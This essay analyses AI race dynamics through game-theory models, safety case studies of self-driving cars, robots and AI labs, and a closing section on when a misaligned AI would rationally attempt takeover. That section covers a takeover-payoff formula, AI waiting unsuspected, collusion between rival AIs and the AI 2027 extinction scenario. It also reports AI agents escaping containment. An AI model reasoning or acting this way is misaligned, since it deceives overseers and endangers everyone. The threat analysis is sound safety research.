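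The race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough that the Americans could forecast when they would finish, and they had become far more secretive. A robot race might change in the same way. A few months' lead may mean little as long as nobody knows which designs will work, but once a factory can copy itself, the side that starts copying first has a more predictable advantage.

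In the races described so far, only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take fewer. This seems closer to a robot race, since the country in second place would also have AI running its factories.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the desire to win from this neglect of harm to others. In the model, three AI companies develop systems that go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. Gan attributes 65% of the extra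 risk to the contest for the prize, based on an average of two ways of doing the calculation. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, that share is 44%.

These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the incentive to win so that companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore provides no evidence on whether companies would race. It is more useful for assessing remedies. Making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the starting share, lowers the risk only from 75% to 54% if they keep racing. One company slowing down also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals match only part of its slowdown.

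### Copying what succeeds

People don't always work out the best response to a rival. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes models in which teams choose in each round whether to follow or ignore safety precautions, and strategies spread when the teams that use them do well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes when safe behaviour is best for the group from when it spreads.

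A team can gain by cutting safety even when all the teams would be better off keeping it. Suppose UNSAFE teams work 1.5 times as fast, always beat SAFE ones to the prize, and lose everything with probability $p$. Two UNSAFE teams earn $1.5(1 - p)$ times as much per year as two SAFE ones, so the teams do better as a group by being SAFE if $p$ is above a third. But when a team is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, it earns more by being UNSAFE until $p$ reaches 78%. If $p$ is between a third and 78%, UNSAFE behavior can therefore spread even though it makes every team poorer. If $p$ is below a third, the teams are better off going fast, and a rule against it would help only if their failures hurt other people.

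Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them one and a half and earned them more right away. Each unsafe move also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% had no significant effect on how often people played unsafe, and neither did their general attitude to risk. Players were considerably more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so.

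Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for both patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so the results need repeating. The experiment is some evidence that people in a race pay more attention to their rival than to the size of the danger. But the players risked only their own winnings, so it can't show how a company would weigh a danger to everyone.

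### Why the first mover might be careful

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They start from the assumptions of the race's supporters, who believe that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. But a system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the state that built it. To gain such an advantage before rivals caught up, the system would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving its developers little time to find ways of controlling it. The assumptions used to justify the race therefore also imply that it is dangerous, since a state that lost control of the system would not get the advantage it was racing for.

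They add two dangers that don't depend on losing control of the system: a coup by the few people in charge of it and a pre-emptive attack by a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Part of this argument applies directly to robots. A robot workforce that could dominate the world would be a catastrophe for its owner if it stopped obeying. The point about speed is weaker, since a robot economy that doubled every year would leave more time for checks than an AI that improved itself in weeks. The owner might also enjoy years of profit and military power before anything went wrong, so a leader who expected to be out of office by then would have less reason to hold back than Katzke and Futerman's rational state.

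Two states could also run the full risk of a race for an advantage that neither could obtain. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that an AI system might be able to take over or destabilise civilisation without being able to reliably change the balance of power in one country's favour.

Investors normally wait when the outcome is uncertain. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are instead speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that misaligned AI could be catastrophic. Tan's answer is that they are in a preemption game, where waiting gives a rival the chance to move first. Learning more before investing can then be worth less than what a country would lose if its rival won.

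Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that would race despite knowing the danger. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it regards any Chinese superintelligence, controlled or not, as just as disastrous as losing control itself. Building then looks safer, because it carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome instead of 20%. If the United States put China's chance of building at 5%, it would do better to stop.

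### Spending a lead on safety

In the two-team model, a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can take full precautions and still win. In a robot build-up, how far a pause sets a country back depends on the doubling time. If its robot economy doubled once a year, stopping for three months to test the AI that runs the factories would leave the country with 16% less output than if it had kept building. If the economy doubled every three months, the same pause would leave it with 50% less. The slower forecasts for the first doublings therefore suggest that early caution would set a country back fairly little.

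Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine whether the leader in a race between two AI firms would pause. They assume that safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than firms can develop AI, and that danger begins when the leader gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low enough, both firms race. At intermediate levels, both firms may race, or they may follow a strategy called pacing, in which the leader advances to a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. If the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

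The follower keeps racing while the leader waits, so the leader can lose its lead by being cautious. In the pacing strategy, two firms that are level both pause, unless they are already very far ahead of safety research. The strategy is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that abandons it can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts.

A laggard may also take advantage of the leader's caution. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call it "subversion" when the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, concludes that if hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard won't use a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier finding that a larger lead lowers the risk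 when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A larger lead may therefore not make a race safer if the rival is desperate.

### When holding back is the better choice

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher works through the choice between building and holding back. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth −10, and a disaster is worth −90 to both countries. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows country A's average payoff under three assumptions about risk, and country B faces the same choices.

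| Choices | 5% risk, only the winner's AI matters | 20% risk, only the winner's AI matters | 20% risk from each country's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A builds, B holds back | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| A holds back, B builds | −14 | −26 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 | −32.4 |
| Kind of contest | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | No reason to race |

At a 5% risk, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and get −4.5, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if they both held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side would break a promise to hold back if it could get away with it.

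When the risk is 20%, A does best by copying B. If B holds back, A would lose 10 by building and gain nothing, but if B builds, A would rather build too than leave B as the only possible winner. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while either can catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman call the same game a *trust dilemma* and think it describes a race to superintelligence. Both countries building is an equilibrium, and so is both holding back, but both countries prefer the second outcome.

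In the last column, either country's AI can cause a disaster, so a second builder raises the total risk from 20% to 36%. A now does better by holding back even if B builds, so a player who knew these odds would not race. In the essay's basic model, the first AI stops any later one, and this case arises only if disaster is certain. Its author acknowledges in a comment that the case could cover a much wider range of risks if the loser's AI could still cause a catastrophe. Two large robot workforces, each run by AI that nobody had properly checked, might create that situation.

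With only the winner's AI dangerous, the contest changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk exceeds

$$\frac{W}{W + D}$$

where $W$ is the value of winning and $D$ is the size of the loss in a disaster. This is 10% for the table's numbers, or 1% if a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, who claimed that mutual restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50% only if a disaster is no worse than victory is good.

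The formula leaves out the harm of losing to a rival because nobody loses when both countries hold back. That harm matters when a country isn't sure what its rival will do. If the risk is 20%, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that B will too. If the risk is 11%, which barely makes the game a stag hunt, A would have to be about 90% sure. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a country needs only 11% confidence that its rival will hold back. Their optimism about cooperation depends on mutual restraint being that much better than the alternatives.

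### Doubt, mistakes and hatred

These calculations use each side's own estimate of the risk. If B thinks it is 5%, B will build regardless of what A does. A may think it is 20% and see a stag hunt, but once A expects B to build, it builds too, because it prefers −18 to −26. So one optimist can start a race that the other side considers ruinous. Misalignment is also easier to doubt than military power, because it may not show up in tests.

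Roussel and colleagues think governments and the public are becoming more worried, which would make a joint pause more likely. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans said developers should not build superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Such polls show that politicians might find public support for caution, but they don't measure what defence ministries in Washington or Beijing believe.

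A leader can also misjudge its position, and if it doesn't know it is ahead, it can't use its lead to improve safety. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans hurried to catch up. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four, yet by 1965 they had built more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show how a state that believes it is behind takes risks it might otherwise avoid.

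Some leaders might prefer a shared disaster to a rival's victory. That corresponds to enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model. Enmity above 1 wouldn't change the result in the two-team example, because a follower with enmity 1 already takes no precautions. The leading team can still set its safety level equal to its lead, so with a lead of 0.2 the chance of disaster stays at 80%.

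It does change the last column of the table. If defeat is worth −100 instead of −10, A can expect −98 from holding back while B builds, and about −61 from building too. The contest becomes a stag hunt again, and A will race if it expects B to. A government might weigh the two outcomes in much the same way without hatred, if it thinks defeat would mean the end of its country.

Even leaders who agree about the danger may not trust one another to act on it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what happens when each of two firms suspects the other might never stop,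 whatever the danger.

In the part of their model about trust, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each thinks the other is too likely to be reckless, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. An endless race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely only when trust is high. Letting firms detect a rival's stop sooner doesn't always help. With moderate trust, it can make each firm wait for the other to stop first, which may prevent an early stop that would otherwise have been possible.

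## Whether competition has made developers cut safety

The models of a race show when cutting safety would benefit a developer, but not whether developers actually do it. A case supports the third premise only if a developer gave up a precaution because of its rivals. It also matters whether the mistake was soon corrected, since a lasting one is more dangerous. Self-driving cars are a good first case. Their software does only one job, but competing companies have run them on public roads for years, and there have been accidents.

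### Uber's fatal test crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It recognized that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and to rely instead on the person in the driver's seat, who was looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show.

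The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor. Uber had no safety division. Its managers rarely checked the video of operators, although they had caught 18 people breaking the phone rules that way in less than a year.

Uber had also removed two precautions. The first was Volvo's emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In simulations of the crash, this braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber and Volvo said it was switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't choose between conflicting commands. But the companies solved both problems before tests resumed nine months later, so Uber could presumably have solved them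 earlier if it had made them a priority.

The other precaution was a second person in each car. Uber removed that person in autumn 2017, after a new tablet had made it easier for the driver to record events. The company told investigators that the change let it put more test cars on the road, so Uber did give up safety for speed. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some employees had objected on safety grounds, and that Uber planned to open a driverless service in Arizona by the end of 2018.

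It is harder to show that rivals were the reason. The investigators didn't mention competition in their findings. Claims Journal's *Uber Nearing Self-Driving Cars Without Human Backup Driver* (2018), published two months before the crash, quotes the head of Uber's self-driving unit as saying "We're going aggressively too", with roughly the same timetable as Waymo and Cruise. He also said that no car would carry passengers without a backup driver until Uber had shown it was safe. Even without rivals, Uber would have had a reason to hurry, because it was losing a great deal of money and wanted to stop paying drivers.

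Uber stopped testing the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. When tests resumed in Pittsburgh, the cars kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, with Volvo's braking system left on, two people on board, and an alarm that sounded if the driver looked away. Uber also set up a safety department independent of the developers. These large changes came only after a death. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had already been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and that Arizona officials had collected no safety information from the companies.

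### Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes how staff tried to show officials a video the morning after the crash, but technical trouble kept the crucial part from playing. They sent the full video that day but did not correct the report, even in a version filed ten days after the crash.

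A law firm that Cruise paid to review its conduct found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no deliberate deception (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving the regulator a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That admission deserves more weight than a review Cruise paid for, because Cruise had strong reasons to avoid making it.

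The evidence about competition is better for Cruise than for Uber. People who had attended management meetings told Welch that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was determined to establish the service across the country before Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent. After a series of incidents, staff debated putting fewer cars on some San Francisco streets, and these people said Vogt dismissed the concerns. They spoke anonymously, but Craig Glidden, who took over as one of Cruise's presidents, later said something similar, that the company had been "really moving fast and other competitors were not" (quoted in The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business*, 2024).

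Cruise lost the race because it had cut safety to get ahead. California suspended its licence, Vogt resigned, and the company removed nine executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. It returned to testing with two safety drivers per car and a rule that its three top executives must all agree on safety decisions. By then an industry consultant thought Cruise would need three to five years to catch up with Waymo's technology. General Motors stopped paying for the taxi business at the end of 2024.

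Waymo was in the same race as Cruise, in the same city and under the same regulators. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) describes both companies' cars stalling in junctions and blocking emergency vehicles, but it portrays Waymo as cautious while Cruise expanded rapidly. Competition can't be the whole explanation if two competitors behaved so differently. It may affect companies that are behind more than the leader. Waymo had been carrying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix since 2020, and both Uber and Cruise were trying to catch up. But Uber and Cruise also had weaker safety management, and three companies are too few to separate the two explanations.

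On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", after several had driven into roadworks and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, the second such halt that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where Waymo had offered these rides. By the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls and did not yet have a repair for one of the faults.

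These faults do not show that Waymo cut safety. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, *Fortune* reported in November 2026. Such an average can hide a dangerous weakness in one setting, such as roadworks on a freeway. Nothing in the accounts of the halt links it to pressure from rivals. Waymo said nobody had been hurt, so in this case the regulator acted before anyone was injured.

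### Humanoid robots at Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, saying it fired him for warning that its humanoid robots were dangerous. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes his allegations. Gruendel says that when he arrived he found no formal safety procedures or system for reporting incidents. He says the company's leaders approved his safety plan and showed a version of it to investors, but then weakened it. In July 2025 he measured how hard a robot could hit, and calculated that the blow had more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash. By his account, the company largely abandoned work on an emergency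 stop button and dropped another safety feature because somebody disliked how it looked.

Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and that his claims are "falsehoods" it will discredit in court. Modern Robotics &amp; A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) noted in December 2026 that none of the claims had been tested at trial.

Gruendel's complaint blames Figure's goal of bringing a humanoid to market rapidly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). But any start-up spending its investors' money wants to reach the market soon, with or without competitors. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, has called "the collective China" its closest competitor, but he has also said that the company will sell robots to households only once it has proved them safe and reliable. The robots are some way from ready. In September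 2026 Figure reported that they had completed 237 of 420 trials (56%) in homes they had not trained in.

If Gruendel is right, this is the case closest to the robot build-up, because the danger came from strong machines that a broadly capable AI system was controlling near people. The case is not evidence about the effects of competition if Figure is right.

### Pledges and pauses at AI companies

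The developers of general AI systems have talked more openly about competition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to stop training or releasing more capable systems if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

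Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise. It is less certain how much safety was lost, because the promise was about what the company would do in future and was not a safeguard then in use. Anthropic can also argue that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. But the promise would have mattered most when stopping was expensive, which is also when a company is most likely to want to drop it.

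OpenAI had already prepared for a similar situation in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which allowed it to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Having such a clause doesn't mean a company has used it. But if several companies had one, a single careless developer could lead them all to lower their standards, and each could truthfully say that it was only responding to the others.

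In 2026 OpenAI also paused some training without waiting for its rivals, contrary to what sceptics of voluntary restraint would expect. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a system for successful behaviour. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It later wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

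These pauses count against the idea that a company in a race can never stop, but they were short and came after something had already gone wrong. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them in July and broken into another company's online platform, and OpenAI didn't notice for days. An eleven-day pause sets a company back only a little, even if its rivals keep going. We don't yet know whether a leading developer would stop for six months because of a danger that had not yet caused any visible harm.

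### Human control of weapons

Senior American officers often say that a human must stay "in the loop" when machines use force, but Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that this isn't official US policy. The Pentagon directive his team drafted in 2012, which the department revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons. It does not require a person to approve each attack, so the US military could hand over much more of the fighting to machines without repealing any rule.

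Competition has led militaries to let machines fire on their own in one narrow area for decades. Since the 1980s, warships have had defences that crews can set to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because people would react too slowly. Armies and navies have rarely used such modes in battle, and one reason for caution is that Patriot air defences were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Scharre expects the use of such weapons to widen, but he also describes officers as sceptical of systems that sometimes make mistakes. Cavalry officers were sceptical of tanks too, and he thinks performance in battle will decide whether militaries adopt these systems.

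Recent changes have come mainly through contracts. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its agreements with AI suppliers. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and President Trump told government agencies to stop using its products. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic challenged the government's decision in court.

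Anthropic kept its limits here and lost business because of it, in the same month that it gave up its pledge to pause. So a company can yield to competition on one precaution while resisting it on another. Competition between suppliers also gives a powerful customer leverage. A government that wants fewer restrictions can threaten to switch suppliers, but the threat works only if it has an alternative.

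### Forces that push towards safety

Companies know that accidents are expensive. Losing its licence hurt Cruise much more than fines did. It paid $500,000 to settle the criminal charge, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports another $1.5 million fine from the road safety regulator. Cruise lost $3.48 billion in 2023, so the two payments together equalled about five hours of its ordinary losses. A regulator that can stop a business altogether has much more influence than one that can only fine it.

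Customers can also reward caution. The consultant who thought Cruise was years behind added that Waymo was earning money "with trust that Cruise never earned". This works when customers can see the danger and bear some of it themselves, as taxi passengers do. A general who wants faster weapons, or a manufacturer that rents cheap robot labour, may leave most of the risk to other people.

Lawsuits can make developers pay for harm to outsiders and can bring internal documents to light. Besides Gruendel's case, Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a suit against Elon Musk's AI company by a former engineer who now runs a think tank on AI safety. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations are asking a California court for an order against five AI developers, rather than for damages. Their case relies partly on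 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Insurers can charge careless companies more if accidents are common enough to estimate the odds. Neither damages nor insurance would do much about a disaster that cost more than everything the company owns, since the company could never pay for the harm.

These forces have failed even where they were strong. Aircraft makers face close regulation, huge lawsuits and customers who care intensely about safety. But two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that most pilots had never heard of pushed the planes' noses down. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with a new Airbus model had contributed to the crashes. Some customers had also made things worse, because the airlines wanted a plane that their pilots could fly without expensive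 new simulator training. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

In all of these industries, corrections depended on accidents that people could see and that society could survive. The same process would protect people from many faults in robots, such as hitting refrigerators, but it would not help much with an AI system that behaved well until it controlled enough factories to resist correction. Scharre makes a related point about military AI. Engineers can test a self-driving car on the roads where it will operate and count its mistakes, but they can't test under real conditions how a system would judge a surprise nuclear attack. Stock exchanges halt trading when algorithms cause extreme price swings, but he sees no good way to halt the fighting in a war when algorithms malfunction.

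### How to measure the effect of competition

The cases above don't show how often competition leads developers to cut safety. Journalists and investigators write about companies after something goes wrong, and nearly every company that builds advanced machines has competitors. If 90 developers had close rivals and 10 did not, and a tenth of each group cut safety, nine of the ten resulting scandals would involve a company with close rivals. Reporters could point to rivalry in all nine, even though competition had made no difference.

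A fair test would include developers that had no accidents, and would record their precautions before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could count safety staff, hours of testing and supervisors per machine, then check whether these fell after a rival announced a launch date. They would also need to compare these changes with those at similar developers whose rivals had announced nothing. Otherwise they might mistake the effect of better technology for a response to competition, since better software can justify using fewer supervisors.

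They would also have to allow for the quality of each company's technology. Uber's drivers had to take over from the software far more often than its competitors' drivers did. Poor technology could have both put Uber behind and made its cars dangerous, which would look the same as Uber becoming careless because it was behind.

For AI developers, a useful measure would be the time between the end of a model's training and its release. If competition makes developers cut safety, that period should shrink when a rival has just released something better, and the company should skip tests it would otherwise have run. Outsiders rarely have the records to check this, but an auditor with access to them could.

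Experiments can vary competition directly, which no study of real companies can do. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, players took more risks after an opponent had done so. A new version could compare players who have a rival to beat with players who earn the same rewards for progress on their own. This would show how much of the risk-taking comes from the race itself. In a third group, a setback could also wipe out the winnings of people who aren't playing, which would show whether players are more careful when the danger falls on others.

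## How robots change an AI's reasons to take over

Skipping safety checks makes it more likely that a misaligned AI ends up in charge of factories. Considering such an AI's motive, means and opportunity helps in judging whether it would try to take over. Its motive is whatever controlling the world would do to advance its goals. Its means are its tools for physical work and force, which robots would supply. Its opportunity is a time when people couldn't stop the attempt, perhaps because they trusted the AI or because it already ran the machines they would need to resist it.

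The fourth premise is that a large robot economy gives a misaligned AI both the means and a reason to take over. Robots can supply a reason by making a takeover serve the AI's existing goals better, even though building more of them doesn't change those goals.

### When takeover would be the better choice

The comparison in Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, between an AI's best plan for taking over and its best plan without a takeover, can be written as a formula. If the AI has no scruples about the steps along the way, it does better by attempting a takeover when

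$$pS + (1 - p)F > C$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $S$ is the value of success, $F$ is the value of failure and $C$ is the value of continuing to cooperate with people. The AI's own goals determine all three values.

Suppose that, for an AI, a failed takeover is worth 0, because people would switch it off, and cooperating with people is worth 0.5. If a successful takeover is worth only 0.2, because nobody would be left to run the power plants, even guaranteed success is worse than cooperating. If robots can run the power plants and this raises the value of success to 1, attempting a takeover is better than cooperating whenever the chance of success is above 0.5.

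The table gives some other cases, with failure always worth 0.

| Situation | Value of success | Value of cooperation | Takeover is better if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | 0.2 | 0.5 | Never better |
| Robots can do part of the work | 0.6 | 0.5 | 83% |
| Robots can do all the work | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Robots can do all the work, and cooperation pays well | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Robots can do all the work, and people will soon replace the AI | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
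| No robots, and people will soon replace the AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |

Nobody can measure these values for a real system, so the percentages only illustrate how the terms interact. Robots would probably raise $p$ as well as $S$, because whoever controls them could use them to defend data centres and keep people away from the off switch.

Robots alone do not give an AI a motive to take over. An AI with the goals its developers intended would regard a world taken from humans against their will as a disaster, however productive that world was. If it valued both a successful and a failed takeover less than cooperation, it would have no reason to attempt one, whatever the odds of success and however many robots it had.

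Many misaligned systems wouldn't have a motive to take over. Carlsmith points out that to have one, an AI must care about results in the world over a period long enough for it to take over and then use its power. If its only goal is to fetch someone a coffee in the next five minutes, a takeover that takes a year to carry out is useless to it. It must also think of the plan and stick to it. Even then, it might have scruples about taking over, perhaps because training made it averse to lying or killing.

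The usual reply is that a very capable AI would find a way to take over that its scruples didn't rule out. Carlsmith thinks this reply, like much of the older case for AI risk, assumes that takeover would be very easy and that the AI could choose among many routes. A robot economy makes that assumption more plausible, because an AI that already ran the mines, ports and power stations would have more routes to takeover than one that could only send messages.

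### How long an AI would need people

AI systems now depend on human labour for almost everything physical. People build the data centres, keep the electricity on and replace broken parts, and thousands of companies help make the chips. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman says that even AI systems that had secretly gained control of their own software would remain vulnerable for a while, because people could still destroy the servers. The systems would be safe from this only once they controlled human society or had equipment that could keep running without it.

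Shulman describes such equipment as a seed from which industry could regrow. It would have to make the tools that make other tools, and produce more parts than it lost to wear. With today's technology it would be enormous, mainly because making chips requires long supply chains. An AI with a seed could survive a war that destroyed nearly everything else. Shulman thinks the threat of mutual destruction might therefore deter an AI less than it deters governments, particularly as the AI might not care what happened to individual copies of itself. A robot economy would be a full-scale version of this equipment.

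The figure of 0.2 for a takeover without robots assumes that people would be dead or refuse to work afterwards. But conquerors have usually kept conquered people working. Shulman thinks an AI that controlled a country could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in their phones, and put down any rebellion at once. If he is right, success without robots could be worth much more than 0.2, and an AI's need for workers would give it a reason to keep people alive but not to leave them in charge.

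### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The "race" ending of *AI 2027*, one of two that Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote, is the fullest illustration of the fourth premise. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. DeepCent is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

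By December, Agent-5 is advising some of the most powerful people in Washington and could perhaps carry out a coup. It holds off because people could probably still shut it down, and meanwhile it gains more authority by being useful. DeepCent's AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing, since it would do the same in its place. The two systems have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans.

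In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is developing terrifying new weapons, and promises to supply weapons that can counter them. China's AI systems make the same case in Beijing. Both governments urgently expand their militaries and set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones. People who have lost their jobs build the factories with coaching from the AI. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month, about twenty times the rate at which the world's factories now install industrial robots.

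The two countries make peace in 2029 by agreeing to replace both AIs with a jointly designed one. The new AI serves a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned systems, though both countries believe it will serve their people. It could already overpower everyone, but it waits because more robots make success more certain. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and people trust it more with each week that passes without trouble. In mid-2030, when people are getting in the way of its factories, it kills nearly everyone.

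Kokotajlo and colleagues present this scenario as one of many possible futures. It shows how the premises could fit together, but it isn't evidence that they are true. It also poses a problem for the argument about robots. In the scenario, people probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before the robot build-up starts. They therefore lose control because of the race in software, and the robots later allow the AI to do without people.

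Shulman describes a similar sequence. He thinks the decisive loss may come early, when people can no longer control the software but everything still seems to be going well. If he is right, carefully inspecting the robots would come too late. Refusing to build them could still help, because the AI would continue to need people, but the AI's advice might persuade governments to build them anyway.

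### Why an AI might wait, and why it might not

An AI that nobody suspected could wait while people, for their own reasons, built most of what it would need for a takeover, including chips, factories and weapons. The AI would only have to avoid attention. Waiting could therefore increase both its chance of success and the value of what it would control.

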